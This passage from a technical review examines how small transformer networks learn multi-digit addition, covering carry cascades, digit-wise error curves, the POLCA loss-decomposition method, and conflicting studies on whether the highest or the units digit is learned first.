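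The order alone doesn't identify the procedure, however. A network might learn to add the hundreds column first, then the tens, then the units, and only afterwards learn to carry. It would show the same order, but its error rates would level off for a while at 49.5% for the hundreds and 45% for the tens. If the network instead steadily improved an estimate of the sum, its error rates would pass through these values without levelling off. The error rate at which a curve levels off can therefore be more informative than the order in which the curves fall, provided the checkpoints are close enough together to show it.

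### Different procedures with the same averages

Some of these methods have nearly the same error rate at one place. At the hundreds place, looking one column to the right gives an error rate of 4.5%, and estimating with a standard deviation of 5 gives 4%. Their error rates at the other places easily distinguish these two, but one can construct different procedures whose error rates match at every place.

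A procedure might work out all the carries correctly but sometimes leave one out when it writes a digit. A carry comes into the hundreds in 49.5% of sums, so if the procedure leaves out one in eleven of these at random, its error at the hundreds is 4.5%, the same as for one-column lookahead. If it also left out one in eleven carries into the tens, its error there would be 4.1%, compared with 0% for lookahead, and the difference would be easy to see. If it instead leaves out carries only into the hundreds and thousands, at the same rate, its error at the thousands is 4.54%, compared with 4.95% for lookahead. A researcher would need about 11,000 test sums for that gap to reach two standard errors. If the procedure leaves out 9.9% of the carries into the thousands instead of 9.1%, the two procedures have the same error at all four places, however many random sums the researcher tests.

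One-column lookahead and the procedure that drops carries at random still fail on different sums. Lookahead gets the hundreds digit wrong exactly when the tens digits sum to 9 and the units column carries. The random procedure makes ten out of eleven of its hundreds-digit errors when the tens digits alone sum to 10 or more, and lookahead always gets the hundreds digit right in those sums.

Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern of carries, to test whether language models fail where a lookahead procedure would. The first four sums in the next table are examples from these sets, and the fifth was added for this report. The table shows the probability that each procedure gets the hundreds digit wrong.

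| Sum | Tens digits sum to | Carry from units | No carrying | Lookahead | Lookahead, random choice at 9 | Random dropping | Estimate, standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | no | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | no | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | yes | 100% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 38% |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | no | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 38% |
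| 251 + 150 = 401 | 10 | no | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 38% |

The sum 246 + 155 can tell lookahead from random dropping, since the error rate is 100% for lookahead and 9% for random dropping. About 45 of every 1,000 random sums are like this one, with tens digits that add to 9 and a carry from the units, so a researcher can often find enough of them in an existing test set.

The third and fourth sums are less useful for distinguishing lookahead with a random choice from a rough estimate, because both procedures often fail on them. Whenever the tens digits sum to 9, the last two digits of the answer lie between 90 and 99 or between 00 and 08, so the total is close to a multiple of 100 and even a small error in an estimate can change the hundreds digit. A researcher who saw a network fail on these sums might therefore mistake an imprecise estimate of the total for mishandled carry cascades.

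The fifth sum distinguishes these two explanations. It has the same answer as the third, 401, but its tens digits sum to 10, so looking one column to the right is enough to find the carry into the hundreds. This kind of estimate depends only on the true total, so it fails equally often on both sums, while either version of lookahead fails only on 246 + 155. Pairs of sums with the same answer but different carries allow this comparison at any place above the tens.

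A researcher can also compare the digits a network writes with those a procedure would write. For 246 + 155, adding columns without carrying gives 391, while working out each carry only from the digits one column to the right gives 301. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* makes a similar comparison for networks tested on numbers longer than those in their training data. It scores each answer twice, once against the true sum and once against the sum of the operands with their extra high digits removed. The second score measures how often a network answers as if it had ignored those digits.

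One-column lookahead gives the correct answer to 91% of three-digit sums, so a network that adds perfectly would agree with it 91% of the time. Comparing a network's answers with those of lookahead is therefore informative only on the 9% of sums that lookahead gets wrong.

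## Separating the sums that need a carry

A digit-wise error curve averages the few sums that distinguish one procedure from another with all the rest. At the hundreds place of a random two-operand sum, for example, the digit-wise error is a weighted average of four error rates. They depend on what the tens digits add up to and, when that is 9, on whether the units column carries:

E = 0.45 × E(8 or less) + 0.055 × E(9, no carry) + 0.045 × E(9, carry) + 0.45 × E(10 or more)

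If a network that fails only on carry cascades learns half of them, its error falls from 4.5% to 2.25%, which is hard to see on a chart where the error starts at 90%. A network with an overall error of 10% might be wrong 10% of the time on every kind of sum, or wrong on 22% of the sums where the tens digits add up to 10 or more and always right elsewhere. Plotting a separate error curve for each kind of sum would distinguish these two cases.

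### Five subtasks

Quirke and Barez divide addition into five subtasks, three that use a single column and two that combine neighbouring columns. The table shows what each does in 246 + 155 = 401.

| Subtask | What it works out | In 246 + 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Base Add | The last digit of the column sum, ignoring carries | 1 in the units, 9 in the tens, 3 in the hundreds |
| Make Carry 1 | Whether the column sum is 10 or more | Yes in the units (6 + 5 = 11) |
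| Make Sum 9 | Whether the column sum is exactly 9 | Yes in the tens (4 + 5 = 9) |
| Use Carry 1 | The digit after adding a carry made in the column below | The tens digit changes from 9 to 0 |
| Use Sum 9 | The digit after adding a carry that passed through a column summing to 9 | The hundreds digit changes from 3 to 4 |

Use Sum 9 covers all carry cascades, but Quirke and Barez separate short ones from long ones. The carry passes through one column in 25 + 79 = 104 and through two in 123 + 877 = 1000.

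They present the scheme as a description of what any correct method of addition must do. This is too strong, since a precise enough estimate of the total would also give the right answer. The scheme is still a good way to sort test cases, because it depends only on the operands. Each digit of an answer receives no carry (Base Add), a carry made in the column to its right (Use Carry 1), or a carry that the column to its right only passed on (Use Sum 9).

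Quirke and Barez report that these groups make up 61%, 33% and 6% of their training data, which was enriched with extra cascades. They describe these as shares of questions, but the numbers look more like shares of digits, because only 5% of random five-digit sums have no carry anywhere (0.55⁵). Among the five lower digits of the answers to random sums, 61% receive no carry, 36% receive a simple carry and 3% receive a carry through a cascade. The reported shares match these closely, except that cascades replace some of the simple carries.

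### The split curves

The network had one layer and three attention heads, and it wrote five-digit sums in plain format. Quirke and Barez plotted its training loss separately for each digit place and each group. At the tens, hundreds and thousands, the Base Add and Use Carry 1 curves have three phases. They start at the same high loss, then fall quickly, with Base Add falling faster, and finally decline slowly. Quirke and Barez tentatively call these phases "memorisation", "algorithm discovery" and "cleanup", although the first label is doubtful because the network gets new sums at every step.

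The units digit never receives a carry, so it has only a Base Add curve, which settles at a low loss with little noise. At the ten-thousands place, every group's loss starts and stays lower than at the three places below. This difference persisted when Quirke and Barez changed the random seed or used 10 or 15 digits. They conclude that the network calculates this digit differently, but they did not work out how.

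The Use Sum 9 curve is much noisier than the others. Quirke and Barez attribute this to long cascades, which the network cannot do reliably, but small samples would also produce noise. Each training step used 64 sums, so if 6% of the digits at a place belong to this group, each point on the curve averages the losses for about four digits. If the losses in both groups were equally spread, that alone would make the curve about three times as noisy as the one for Base Add.

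The paper's final losses by group are hard to reconcile with its claim about cascades. They are 0.021 for Base Add, 0.001 for simple carries and less than 0.001 for Use Sum 9, so the supposedly hardest group has the lowest loss. Quirke and Barez call these values "not very informative" because the groups differ so much in size. But a group's average loss should not depend much on its size, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

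Better evidence for the failures comes from a follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), in which Quirke, Neo and Barez trained another one-layer network to reproduce the earlier result and tested it on a million five-digit sums. The network got 12,621 of them wrong, or 1.26%. If the test sums were random, this is close to the expected error rate of a procedure that computes each digit from its own column and the two columns to its right. Such a procedure fails when a column produces a carry and the next two columns to the left both sum to 9. This pattern can start in three places in a five-digit sum, so the expected failure rate is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35%.

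That fits the original finding that the network could do short cascades but not long ones. However, it doesn't fit the follow-up's example, where the one-layer network answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. A network would give that answer if it checked only one column to the right for a carry, and if it always did so, it would fail on 17% of random five-digit sums.

### Prerequisite, frequency or difficulty?

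Quirke and Barez expected Use Carry 1 to lag behind Base Add because they thought a network has to add a column accurately before it can add a carry to the result. The lag fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. Their predicted order also took into account how common each subtask is and how much the loss would fall once the network learned it (about 50% for Base Add and 5% for Use Sum 9). Base Add is both the most basic subtask and the most common, so either reason could explain why the network learns it first.

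It is also unclear how the two subtasks depend on each other. If every training sum had a carry into the tens, a network could learn to write the last digit of a + b + 1 directly, without learning to write the last digit of a + b. And a network that gets all the carry-free digits right must also process information about carries, since it has to detect when there is no carry.

Suppose a network computes the column sum but has no information about the incoming carry. It minimises its loss by giving each of the two candidate digits the probability of its case. At the tens, the probabilities are 55% without a carry and 45% with one, so the loss is 0.60 on digits that need no carry and 0.80 on digits that need one. At the thousands of a five-digit sum, the split is almost even and both losses are about 0.69. The difference in frequency can therefore produce a lag on carry digits at the tens,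 but hardly any at the thousands, where Quirke and Barez also found a lag.

Error rates would give a very different impression of the same network. At the thousands digit, carry-free sums are very slightly more common, so a network that always wrote its most probable digit would never add a carry there. Its error would be 0% on digits that receive no carry and 100% on the rest. To a researcher who plotted errors instead of losses, the network would seem to have mastered one skill and learned nothing of the other, though it had guessed "no carry" every time.

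A researcher can separate the explanations by changing how common each case is and retraining the network. If carries made up most of the training data and the network still learned the carry-free digits first, frequency could not be the reason. Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test by adding more cascades to the training data of a one-layer network. The network trained faster but did not reach a lower loss. Using four or five attention heads instead of three did not lower the loss either. The smallest network that reached a much lower loss had two layers with three heads each. With five-digit operands, it made no errors on a million test sums.

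Rarity therefore affected how quickly the network learned, but the network's size limited what it could eventually learn. This is good evidence that the one-layer network did not fail on long cascades merely because it had seen too few. It is less informative about the lag between Base Add and Use Carry 1, which could arise because the network learns common cases faster.

Two other experiments suggest that carrying can be difficult in itself. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) compares rules for what to carry in bases 3 to 5. The networks trained on all pairs of three-digit numbers, so the operands were equally common under every rule. Rules that always carry the same value, as ordinary addition does, were among those the networks learned best, while many rules with several carry values were much harder. The form of the carry rule therefore affects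 how well networks learn even when the operands are the same, although the rules may also differ in how often they produce a carry.

The other experiment separates the effect of carrying from the effect of the numbers' size. *Towards a curriculum for neural networks to simulate symbolic arithmetic* (Lozano Iglesias, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tests networks on 192 problems from a psychology experiment with human participants. Half the problems have sums below 40, and half have sums between 60 and 100. In each half, 48 problems need a carry and 48 don't. Smaller sums came up more often during training, as small numbers do in everyday life. After training, the networks made more errors on sums with a carry and on larger sums. The researchers attribute the effect of size to how often the sums appeared in training, and the effect of carrying to the arithmetic itself.

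Frequency is an unlikely cause of the carry effect here, since the sampling formula implies that about 43% of the training problems had a carry from the units. The network's design offers another explanation. The network, which is not a transformer, has one module that finds the last digit of each single-digit sum, another that finds the carry, and a final one that multiplies their outputs by learned weights and adds them up. A badly set weight for the carry from the units does no harm when that carry is zero, but it can cause errors when there is a carry. The extra errors could therefore come from this way of combining the modules, which a transformer need not share.

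### Finding carries without labelling them

Sorting digits by their carries requires a researcher to know in advance that carries matter. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) asked whether they could find the groups from the training record without this knowledge. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. Every 20 training steps, they measured its loss on 1,250 test sums with four-digit answers, which gave a separate loss curve for each of the 5,000 output tokens.

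A program first grouped tokens whose loss curves had similar shapes. The groups largely matched the digit places, but none matched the carries. The highest share of carries in any group was 51.4%, which is hardly better than chance because between 45% and 50% of all tens and hundreds digits receive a carry.

A likely reason is that the loss on one token reflects several things the network is learning. To output the tens digit of a sum with a carry, it has to add the tens column and detect the carry. If it learns both gradually and at overlapping times, the loss curve for that token looks much like the curve for any other tens digit. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each curve into parts before grouping, using a method they call Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

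The method treats the network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Training moves the point through this space, and the method asks how much of each token's change in loss came from movement in a given direction. It has five steps:

1. Choose the directions. Every 200 training steps, a program finds the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions it has already chosen. Over 10,000 steps this gives 50 directions. (In mathematical terms, each is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, after removing the earlier directions.)
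2. Divide up the changes in loss. For each token, each direction and each interval between checkpoints, the program estimates how much the loss changed because of movement in that direction.
3. Add up these changes over time, so that every token has a separate curve for each direction.
4. Remove the directions along which the average loss rises, since these probably reflect back-and-forth movement instead of learning. For each remaining direction, also remove the tokens whose loss rises along it. This removes about 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens on average.
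5. Group the remaining curves separately for each direction. The same token can then belong to one group for its digit place and another for its carry.

The estimate in step 2 is

change in loss ≈ g × s + ½ × c × s²

where s is how far the weights moved in the chosen direction, g is the slope of that token's loss in that direction, and c is how sharply the loss curves there. For example, if the slope is −2, the weights move by 0.1 and the curvature is 4, the change is −0.2 + 0.02 = −0.18. Calculating the curvature for every token would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature of the average loss.

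With the curves split in this way, carries made up 97.3% of one group. That group contained about 74% of the relevant carry tokens, not counting those that the grouping program had set aside as outliers. An older method, which divides the change in loss among individual weights instead of directions, reached a carry share of 79.2%. In 35.5% of POLCA's groups, the sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves had such a late change.

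The figure of 0.973 is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from many groups across up to 50 directions, and the researchers chose the grouping settings and the type of direction because they worked well on this task. With random directions, the best group still had a carry share of 0.902. Chance alone can't explain a share that high, because each group had at least 150 tokens. This result suggests that splitting the loss matters more for finding carries than the choice of directions. The choice of directions mattered much more for late changes, which appeared in only 3.1% of the groups with random directions.

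POLCA is a white-box method that needs the network's weights at many checkpoints and the gradient of the loss for each token. Addition also allows a much simpler method, because the operands are enough to tell which digits need a carry. POLCA is more useful where nobody knows the right groups beforehand, and Kangaslahti and colleagues also apply it to a small network trained on Wikipedia. Even then, a person has to work out what the tokens in a group have in common.

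The lag between Base Add and Use Carry 1 does not seem to be a general feature of learning to add. When Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled the carries themselves and plotted the ordinary losses, digits with and without a carry did not have clearly different curves. If a network always had to master carry-free digits first, the curves should have shown a gap. Their network was deeper than that of Quirke and Barez and added shorter numbers, so the two results can both be right.

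### Building test sets by carry

A researcher who wants separate curves needs enough sums of each kind. About 45 of 1,000 random sums are cascades into the hundreds. If a network fails on half of them, the measured error on cascades has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. Drawing 1,000 such cascades reduces it to 1.6 points. The researcher can easily draw them by choosing digits column by column instead of whole numbers, with a units pair that sums to at least 10, a tens pair that sums to 9 and any pair for the hundreds. Weighting the error on each kind of sum by its share among random sums, as in the formula for the hundreds digit, then gives the ordinary digit-wise error.

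Kruthoff divides three-digit sums into five classes by which columns carry. His data contain every pair of numbers with a total below 1,000, so nothing carries into the thousands. The shares below come from counting the 500,500 pairs.

| Columns that carry | Example | Digits that receive a carry | Share of sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 + 124 = 355 | None | 33.2% |
| Tens only | 252 + 163 = 415 | Hundreds | 22.3% |
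| Units only | 236 + 145 = 381 | Tens | 22.3% |
| Both, each without help | 268 + 175 = 443 | Tens and hundreds | 18.2% |
| Both, the tens only because of the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | Tens and hundreds | 4.0% |

The last two classes have carries in the same places, so a test set that only balanced sums with and without a carry could miss the difference between them. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of carries inside language models, uses sets balanced this way, with 1,000 three-digit problems for each of the units, tens and hundreds. Such sets are enough to test whether a model registers a carry, but cascades would make up only about a tenth of the carries out of the tens column unless the researcher added more.

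Sums with carries tend to have larger operands, because digits that add up to 10 or more average 6.3, compared with 4.5 for random digits. If a network does worse on these sums, the size of the numbers might be the reason. Lozano Iglesias and colleagues deal with this by using four groups, which include small and large sums both with and without a carry.

Zhao and colleagues built three test sets of sums that random sampling neglects. They trained separate networks to add two, three and four numbers in reverse format and used checkpoints with an accuracy above 97% on ordinary test sums. The three sets are:

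- Hard carries: every operand has three digits, and every column passes on the largest possible carry, which is 1 for two operands and 3 for four. An example is 999 + 999 = 1998.
- Close numbers: the operands have three digits and differ only in the units, as in 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 = 1260.
- Edge results: the total is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, as in 928 + 724 + 349 = 2001.

The next table gives the share of completely correct answers for each kind of sum, and how often that kind occurs among random sums. The frequencies come from counting digit combinations.

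| Test set | Accuracy, two operands | Three | Four | Share of random sums, two operands | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carries | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% | 13% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Close numbers | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% | 0.9% | 0.009% | 0.00009% |
| Edge results | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Accuracy falls as the number of operands rises, but hard carries and close numbers also become rarer in training. Hard carries are common with two operands. With four, only about 107 of the million training sums would have a hard carry, and about one would have close numbers. The lower accuracy could come from the extra operands, the rarity of the sums or both. Edge results are equally common in all three cases, so the drop in their accuracy from 98.03% to 95.25% gives a fairer comparison.

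The drops in accuracy are also modest. A network that scores just above 97% on ordinary sums and 97.07% on close numbers shows almost no drop. For hard carries and edge results with four operands, accuracy is about two percentage points or more below that on ordinary sums.

With two operands, the results rule out a procedure that looks only one column to the right. If the researchers drew the hard-carry sums evenly, 31% of them contain a cascade, so this procedure would get just 69% right. It would get about 41% right on edge results around 1,000, because nearly every total of 1,000, 1,001 or 1,002 involves a cascade. The network scored 99.99% on the hard-carry sums and 98.03% on the edge results, so it must get most cascades right. Close numbers don't test this, because two operands with the same tens digit have an even sum in that column, which can't be 9, and the same is true of the hundreds.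 One-column lookahead would therefore score 100% on them.

The cause of the errors is harder to identify for four operands. In about 91% of the hard-carry sums, at least one column reaches its full carry of 3 only when the carry from the column below is added, so errors on these sums could come from mishandled carries. On edge results, a slightly imprecise estimate of the total would also cause errors. Exact-match accuracy cannot distinguish these causes, but scoring each digit place separately on the same test sets would show where the errors occur.

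## Which digits networks learn first

Researchers who plot a separate error curve for each digit place agree that the curves fall at different times, but they disagree about the order. Some find that a network learns the highest digit first and the units digit last, while others find that it learns the units digit first. The order matters because researchers may use it to guess at the network's procedure. A network that steadily improved an estimate of the total would learn the highest digit first, and one that learned to add columns before it learned to carry would learn the units digit first.

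The table lists the orders in which networks learn the digits in addition, as reported by six studies. The oldest result is from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022). *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu and colleagues) reports the clearest case of units-first learning.

| Study | Sums | Network and format | Measure | Reported order |
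|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four operands (also two), 0 to 999 | Six layers, plain and reverse | Error rate | Thousands, hundreds, tens, units |
| *Principled Understanding of Generalization* | Two operands, the longer with four or five digits | Six layers, reverse | Fit to the true digits (R²) | Highest places first, then lower ones |
| Gopalani and Hu | Two operands, up to four digits | Shallow, reverse | Accuracy | Leading 0 or 1 first, the rest later |
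| Quirke and Barez | Two operands, five digits | One layer, plain | Training loss | Leading 0 or 1 fastest |
| Nanda and Lieberum | Two operands, five digits | One layer, plain | Loss | Varies between runs, but the top two places tend to come first |
| Qiu and colleagues | Two operands, five digits | One layer, plain | Training loss | Units fastest, higher places slower |

### Evidence for the highest digit first

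Zhao and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence. In plain format, their standard network learned the two highest places first, then the tens digit after about 25,000 training steps and the units digit after about 40,000. At 512 sums per step, it went through its million training sums about 13 times before it learned the tens and 20 times before it learned the units. The network learned the digits in the same order in the reverse format, which should favour the units digit because the network writes it first and can work it out from a single column. Learning was slower overall in this format, and the error fell in four separate sharp drops.

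A result in plain format alone would be ambiguous because the thousands digit has the highest place value and is also the first digit the network writes. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried two more arrangements of the answer. The table shows all four, with 1740 as an example.

| Arrangement | Order in which the network writes the places | 1740 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Thousands, hundreds, tens, units | 1740 |
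| Reverse | Units, tens, hundreds, thousands | 0471 |
| "2143" | Hundreds, thousands, units, tens | 7104 |
| "3412" | Tens, units, thousands, hundreds | 4017 |

Across the four arrangements, each digit place appears once in each writing position. The network learned the places from highest to lowest in all four, so writing position cannot explain this order. The order also stayed the same when the operands' digits were reversed, and when the network trained on windows cut at random from a long string of sums instead of on one sum at a time.

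The order also held in repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues describe the original reverse-format run, two with other random seeds, and a fourth in which the drops came at different times but in the same order. If only half of all runs followed this order, the chance of seeing it in all four would be 1 in 16, so frequent exceptions are unlikely.

Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern in three larger networks. They trained versions with about 20 million and 100 million parameters, and fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters that had already learned from ordinary text. This evidence is weaker because the charts show the errors at one fixed training step instead of the full curves. A low error at the thousands place could partly reflect the fact that guessing gives an error of only 54% there, compared with 90% at the hundreds, tens and units. Differences among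 those three places are therefore more informative.

*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* reports a similar order for two operands. It uses decision trees to approximate the rule for each digit and tracks R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when predictions match the true values exactly. When the longer operand had four digits, the fit improved first at the fourth and fifth places of the answer, then at the lower places.

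But the same paper says elsewhere that the network learns these two places last. Both statements could be true if the network quickly gets the top places roughly right but takes much longer to get them right on shorter numbers, which were not in its training data. R² may add to the confusion because it can be high even when the predicted digits are only close to the correct ones. If digits were evenly distributed and every predicted digit were off by one, R² would be about 0.88 and the error rate would be 100%.

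### Exceptions to the order

One variant that Zhao and colleagues tested follows the order only at first. In an ordinary text-generating transformer, each position can draw only on earlier positions. This variant, called encoder-only next-token prediction, lets every position draw on the whole text so far and recalculates everything each time it adds a digit. During 800,000 steps of reverse-format training, the thousands and hundreds errors fell first, while the tens and units errors stayed near 90%. The tens error then began to fall before the units error, but the units error later dropped below it.

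Two other variants never learned the units digit. The standard network has a separate embedding for each position in the text. Zhao and colleagues replaced these with rotary embeddings in one variant and with the T5 model's relative position biases in the other. Both methods represent the distance between tokens. Each network learned the thousands, hundreds and tens in that order, but its units error remained high after more than two million steps, or over a billion training sums counting repeats. If the units error stayed at the guessing rate, at most about one answer in ten could be completely right.

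Zhao and colleagues also had networks write intermediate work, known as a scratchpad, before the answer. In one version, the network grouped the operands' digits by place, so that 811 + 856 + 239 + 313 became 100(8 + 8 + 2 + 3) + 10(1 + 5 + 3 + 1) + 1(1 + 6 + 9 + 3). In another, it also wrote the column sums, 21, 10 and 19, before the total of 2219. The two versions changed learning in different ways, but in neither did the networks clearly learn the digits in order from the units up. This is surprising for the second version, because only the carrying remains once the column sums are written.

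### Multiplication from both ends

The groups that disagree about addition largely agree that networks learning to multiply by a single digit learn the outer digits of the answer before the middle ones. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a one-digit number. The error fell from the highest digit downward and, at the same time, from the units digit upward, and the units digit was nearly perfect before many of the higher ones. They found the same two-way order with other arrangements of the output and with numbers of up to 50 digits. Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network, which multiplied five-digit numbers by one digit, learned the units digit and the highest digit before the four between them.

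The first and last digits of a product are simpler than the ones in between. The units digit depends on only one pair of digits, and the highest digit of a six-digit product is the carry from the place below. The digits in between depend on both a product and a carry.

The top-down half of the learning order in the 40-digit experiment may partly be an effect of number length. The training numbers are equally likely to have any maximum length from 1 to 40 digits, so most products don't reach the highest places, and the scoring rule fills those with zeros. If the test products have the same mix of lengths, a network that always guessed 0 would be wrong about 1.5% of the time in the 41st place, 42% in the 21st and 73% in the units. The high places would therefore have low error rates before the network had learned any multiplication. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zhao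 and colleagues also find that the network's predictions start to depend on the relevant operand digits early at both ends.

### Evidence for the units digit first

Qiu and colleagues trained a one-layer network on plain-format sums whose digits were all random, using 64 sums per step for 5,000 steps. The loss on the units digit fell much faster than the loss on any other digit, which they attribute to the units column having no carry-in. They think the higher digits took longer because the network had to account for carries from lower digits.

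The result conflicts most directly with that of Quirke and Barez, who used almost the same set-up. Both groups trained one-layer networks on five-digit addition in plain format, plotted the training loss for each digit, and report 5,000 training steps with 64 sums per step. But Quirke and Barez found that their networks learned the leading digit, which can only be 0 or 1, much earlier than the others. One known difference is that they added extra carry cascades to their training data. It is hard to see why this would favour the leading digit, since cascades make that digit harder to predict.

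The two descriptions may refer to different stages of learning. Quirke and Barez also write that the units digit, "once discovered", quickly reaches the lowest loss with the least noise. A network can start learning one digit after another and still finish learning it first, as the encoder-only variant did with the units digit relative to the tens.

In the same run, the leading digit can be the first to reach a loss of 1 and the units digit the first to reach 0.05. Without using the operands, a network can learn that the leading digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which reduces the loss on that digit from 2.30 to 0.69. If it then uses only the highest column, it can predict the leading digit with certainty unless that column sums to 9. This happens in 10% of problems, so the average loss is 0.069. The network needs a second column to reach 0.0069. The loss on the units digit stays at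 2.30 until the network uses the operands, but one column is enough to bring it down to almost zero.

The final losses that Quirke and Barez report fit a pattern of learning from both ends. From the highest digit to the units, they are below 0.001, below 0.001, 0.003, 0.008, 0.046 and 0.001. The tens digit accounts for more than three quarters of the total. The two highest digits have lower losses than the units digit, so the statement that the units digit has the lowest loss is slightly wrong. Final losses don't show when each digit improved, but these suggest that the network learns digits from the highest down, with the units digit as an exception.

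Other work with shallow networks also suggests that they learn the leading digit early. Gopalani and Hu trained a shallow transformer to add two numbers of up to four digits in reverse format. During the long plateau in the loss, the network already predicted the leading 0 or 1, although it wrote that digit last. In two of their other tasks, both involving sums over a list, the network first learned to predict the first output symbol, which it only had to copy from the input. In each of these tasks, the network seems to have learned the easiest symbol first, wherever it came in the output.

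The order in which networks learn digits can change, as Quirke quotes from Nanda and Lieberum, so no single order should be treated as fixed. The top two places tend to be learned first, but this is only partly explained by the first place being easier because it can only be 0 or 1. That doesn't explain why networks also learn the second place early.

### Whether either order is human-like

Zhao and colleagues call the highest-first order "non-human". They think people naturally master the units first and then work upward, as in the schoolbook method. Qiu and colleagues conclude that their network resembles human learners, because it learned simpler subtasks faster than complex ones.

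These claims use different standards. Zhao and colleagues compare the order in which a network learns digits with the order in which a person calculates them. Those orders need not match, since someone who has only half learned addition might be good at rough estimates and bad at exact answers. Qiu and colleagues ask whether networks learn easy parts before hard ones. By that standard, learning the leading 0 or 1 first would also count as human-like. By contrast, *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* concludes that networks learn the hardest places first. Its networks learned the highest places first, and it counts those places as hard because of the gap in its training data.

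Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues compare their curves with digit-by-digit errors from people learning to add. Without such data, the labels reflect what each group counts as human learning more than they describe the networks. Experiments on networks can still settle whether the units error falls before or after the others.

### What could explain the conflict

The number of operands can't by itself explain the conflict, because Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on two operands, in both plain and reverse format, and found that they still learned the highest digit first. The number of operands may still affect how long the units digit takes to learn. With two operands, the units digit depends on one of 100 pairs of digits, while with four it depends on one of 10,000 combinations, so a network might learn it early with two operands and late with four.

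Which digit appears to be learned first may also depend on whether learning is measured by loss or error rate. Suppose a network always gives the correct tens digit a probability of 40% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits. Its most probable digit is always right, so its error rate is 0%, but its loss is 0.92. For the units digit, suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 99% in four sums out of five and 10% in the fifth, where a wrong digit is more probable. Its error rate is then 20%, but its loss is only 0.47. The tens digit is therefore ahead by error rate, although the units digit has the lower loss.

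This could contribute to the conflict but is unlikely to explain all of it. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the average training loss drops at the same times as the digit-wise errors, which suggests that loss curves for each place would show much the same order. Teacher forcing doesn't easily explain the conflict either. Under free generation, earlier mistakes can make a later digit look worse, but the units digit was still learned last in reverse format, where no other answer digits come before it.

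Training length also looks like a weak explanation. Qiu and colleagues used 320,000 sums in total, whereas the four-operand network of Zhao and colleagues needed about 20 million, counting repeats, to learn the units digit in plain format. But Qiu and colleagues report that a network with three attention heads got 99.9% of its test sums right, so it had learned every digit place by the end, and longer training could not have changed which digit it learned first.

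Other training settings also differ. Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, ten times that of Qiu and colleagues, and batches eight times as large. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Nobody has tested whether these settings affect the order in which networks learn the digits.

The easy leading digit can account for the early drops found by Quirke and Barez and by Gopalani and Hu. It cannot directly explain why the networks of Zhao and colleagues learned the hundreds before the tens and the tens before the units, because those places have the same guessing rate. The central disagreement remains even when the leading digit is left out, because the units digit comes early in the one-layer network of Qiu and colleagues and late in the six-layer networks.

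Depth is the most promising explanation for the different learning orders. The two studies that report a highest-first order across several places both used networks with at least six layers. Results from one-layer networks are more mixed and fit a pattern in which the leading digit and the units digit are both learned early. But these studies come from different laboratories, and their methods differ in many other ways. Zhao and colleagues report no addition experiments on networks with fewer than six layers, so their results can't show whether the order changes in shallower ones.

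### Rules for reading a learning order

The next table uses invented errors to show how much the reported order of learning can depend on how a researcher interprets them. The errors are for a single imaginary network that adds two numbers between 0 and 999. Guessing gives an error of 50% on the thousands digit and 90% on each of the others.

| Training step | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
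|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 60% | 88% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 48% | 60% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 4% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

If a digit counts as learned once its error is 50% or less, the thousands digit qualifies at step 1,000, when the network is only guessing. A fairer measure subtracts the error from the guessing rate and asks what share of the guessing errors the network has eliminated:

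sᵢ(t) = (Bᵢ − Eᵢ(t)) / Bᵢ

Here Eᵢ(t) is the digit-wise error at place i after t steps, and Bᵢ is the guessing rate at that place. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a digit that is always right. With a threshold of 0.5, the thousands digit qualifies first, at step 2,000, followed by the units at 3,000 and the hundreds and tens at 4,000. With a threshold of 0.95, the units digit qualifies first, at step 4,000, followed by the tens at 5,000, while the hundreds and thousands have not yet reached the threshold. Researchers using different thresholds could therefore correctly report either that this network learns the highest digit first or that it learns the units first.

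Four rules follow from this example and from the published results:

- **Choose the threshold before looking at the curves, and report at least two.** A low one shows when a digit starts to improve and a high one shows when the network has nearly mastered it. A digit should stay past the threshold at later checkpoints, so that a brief fluctuation doesn't count.
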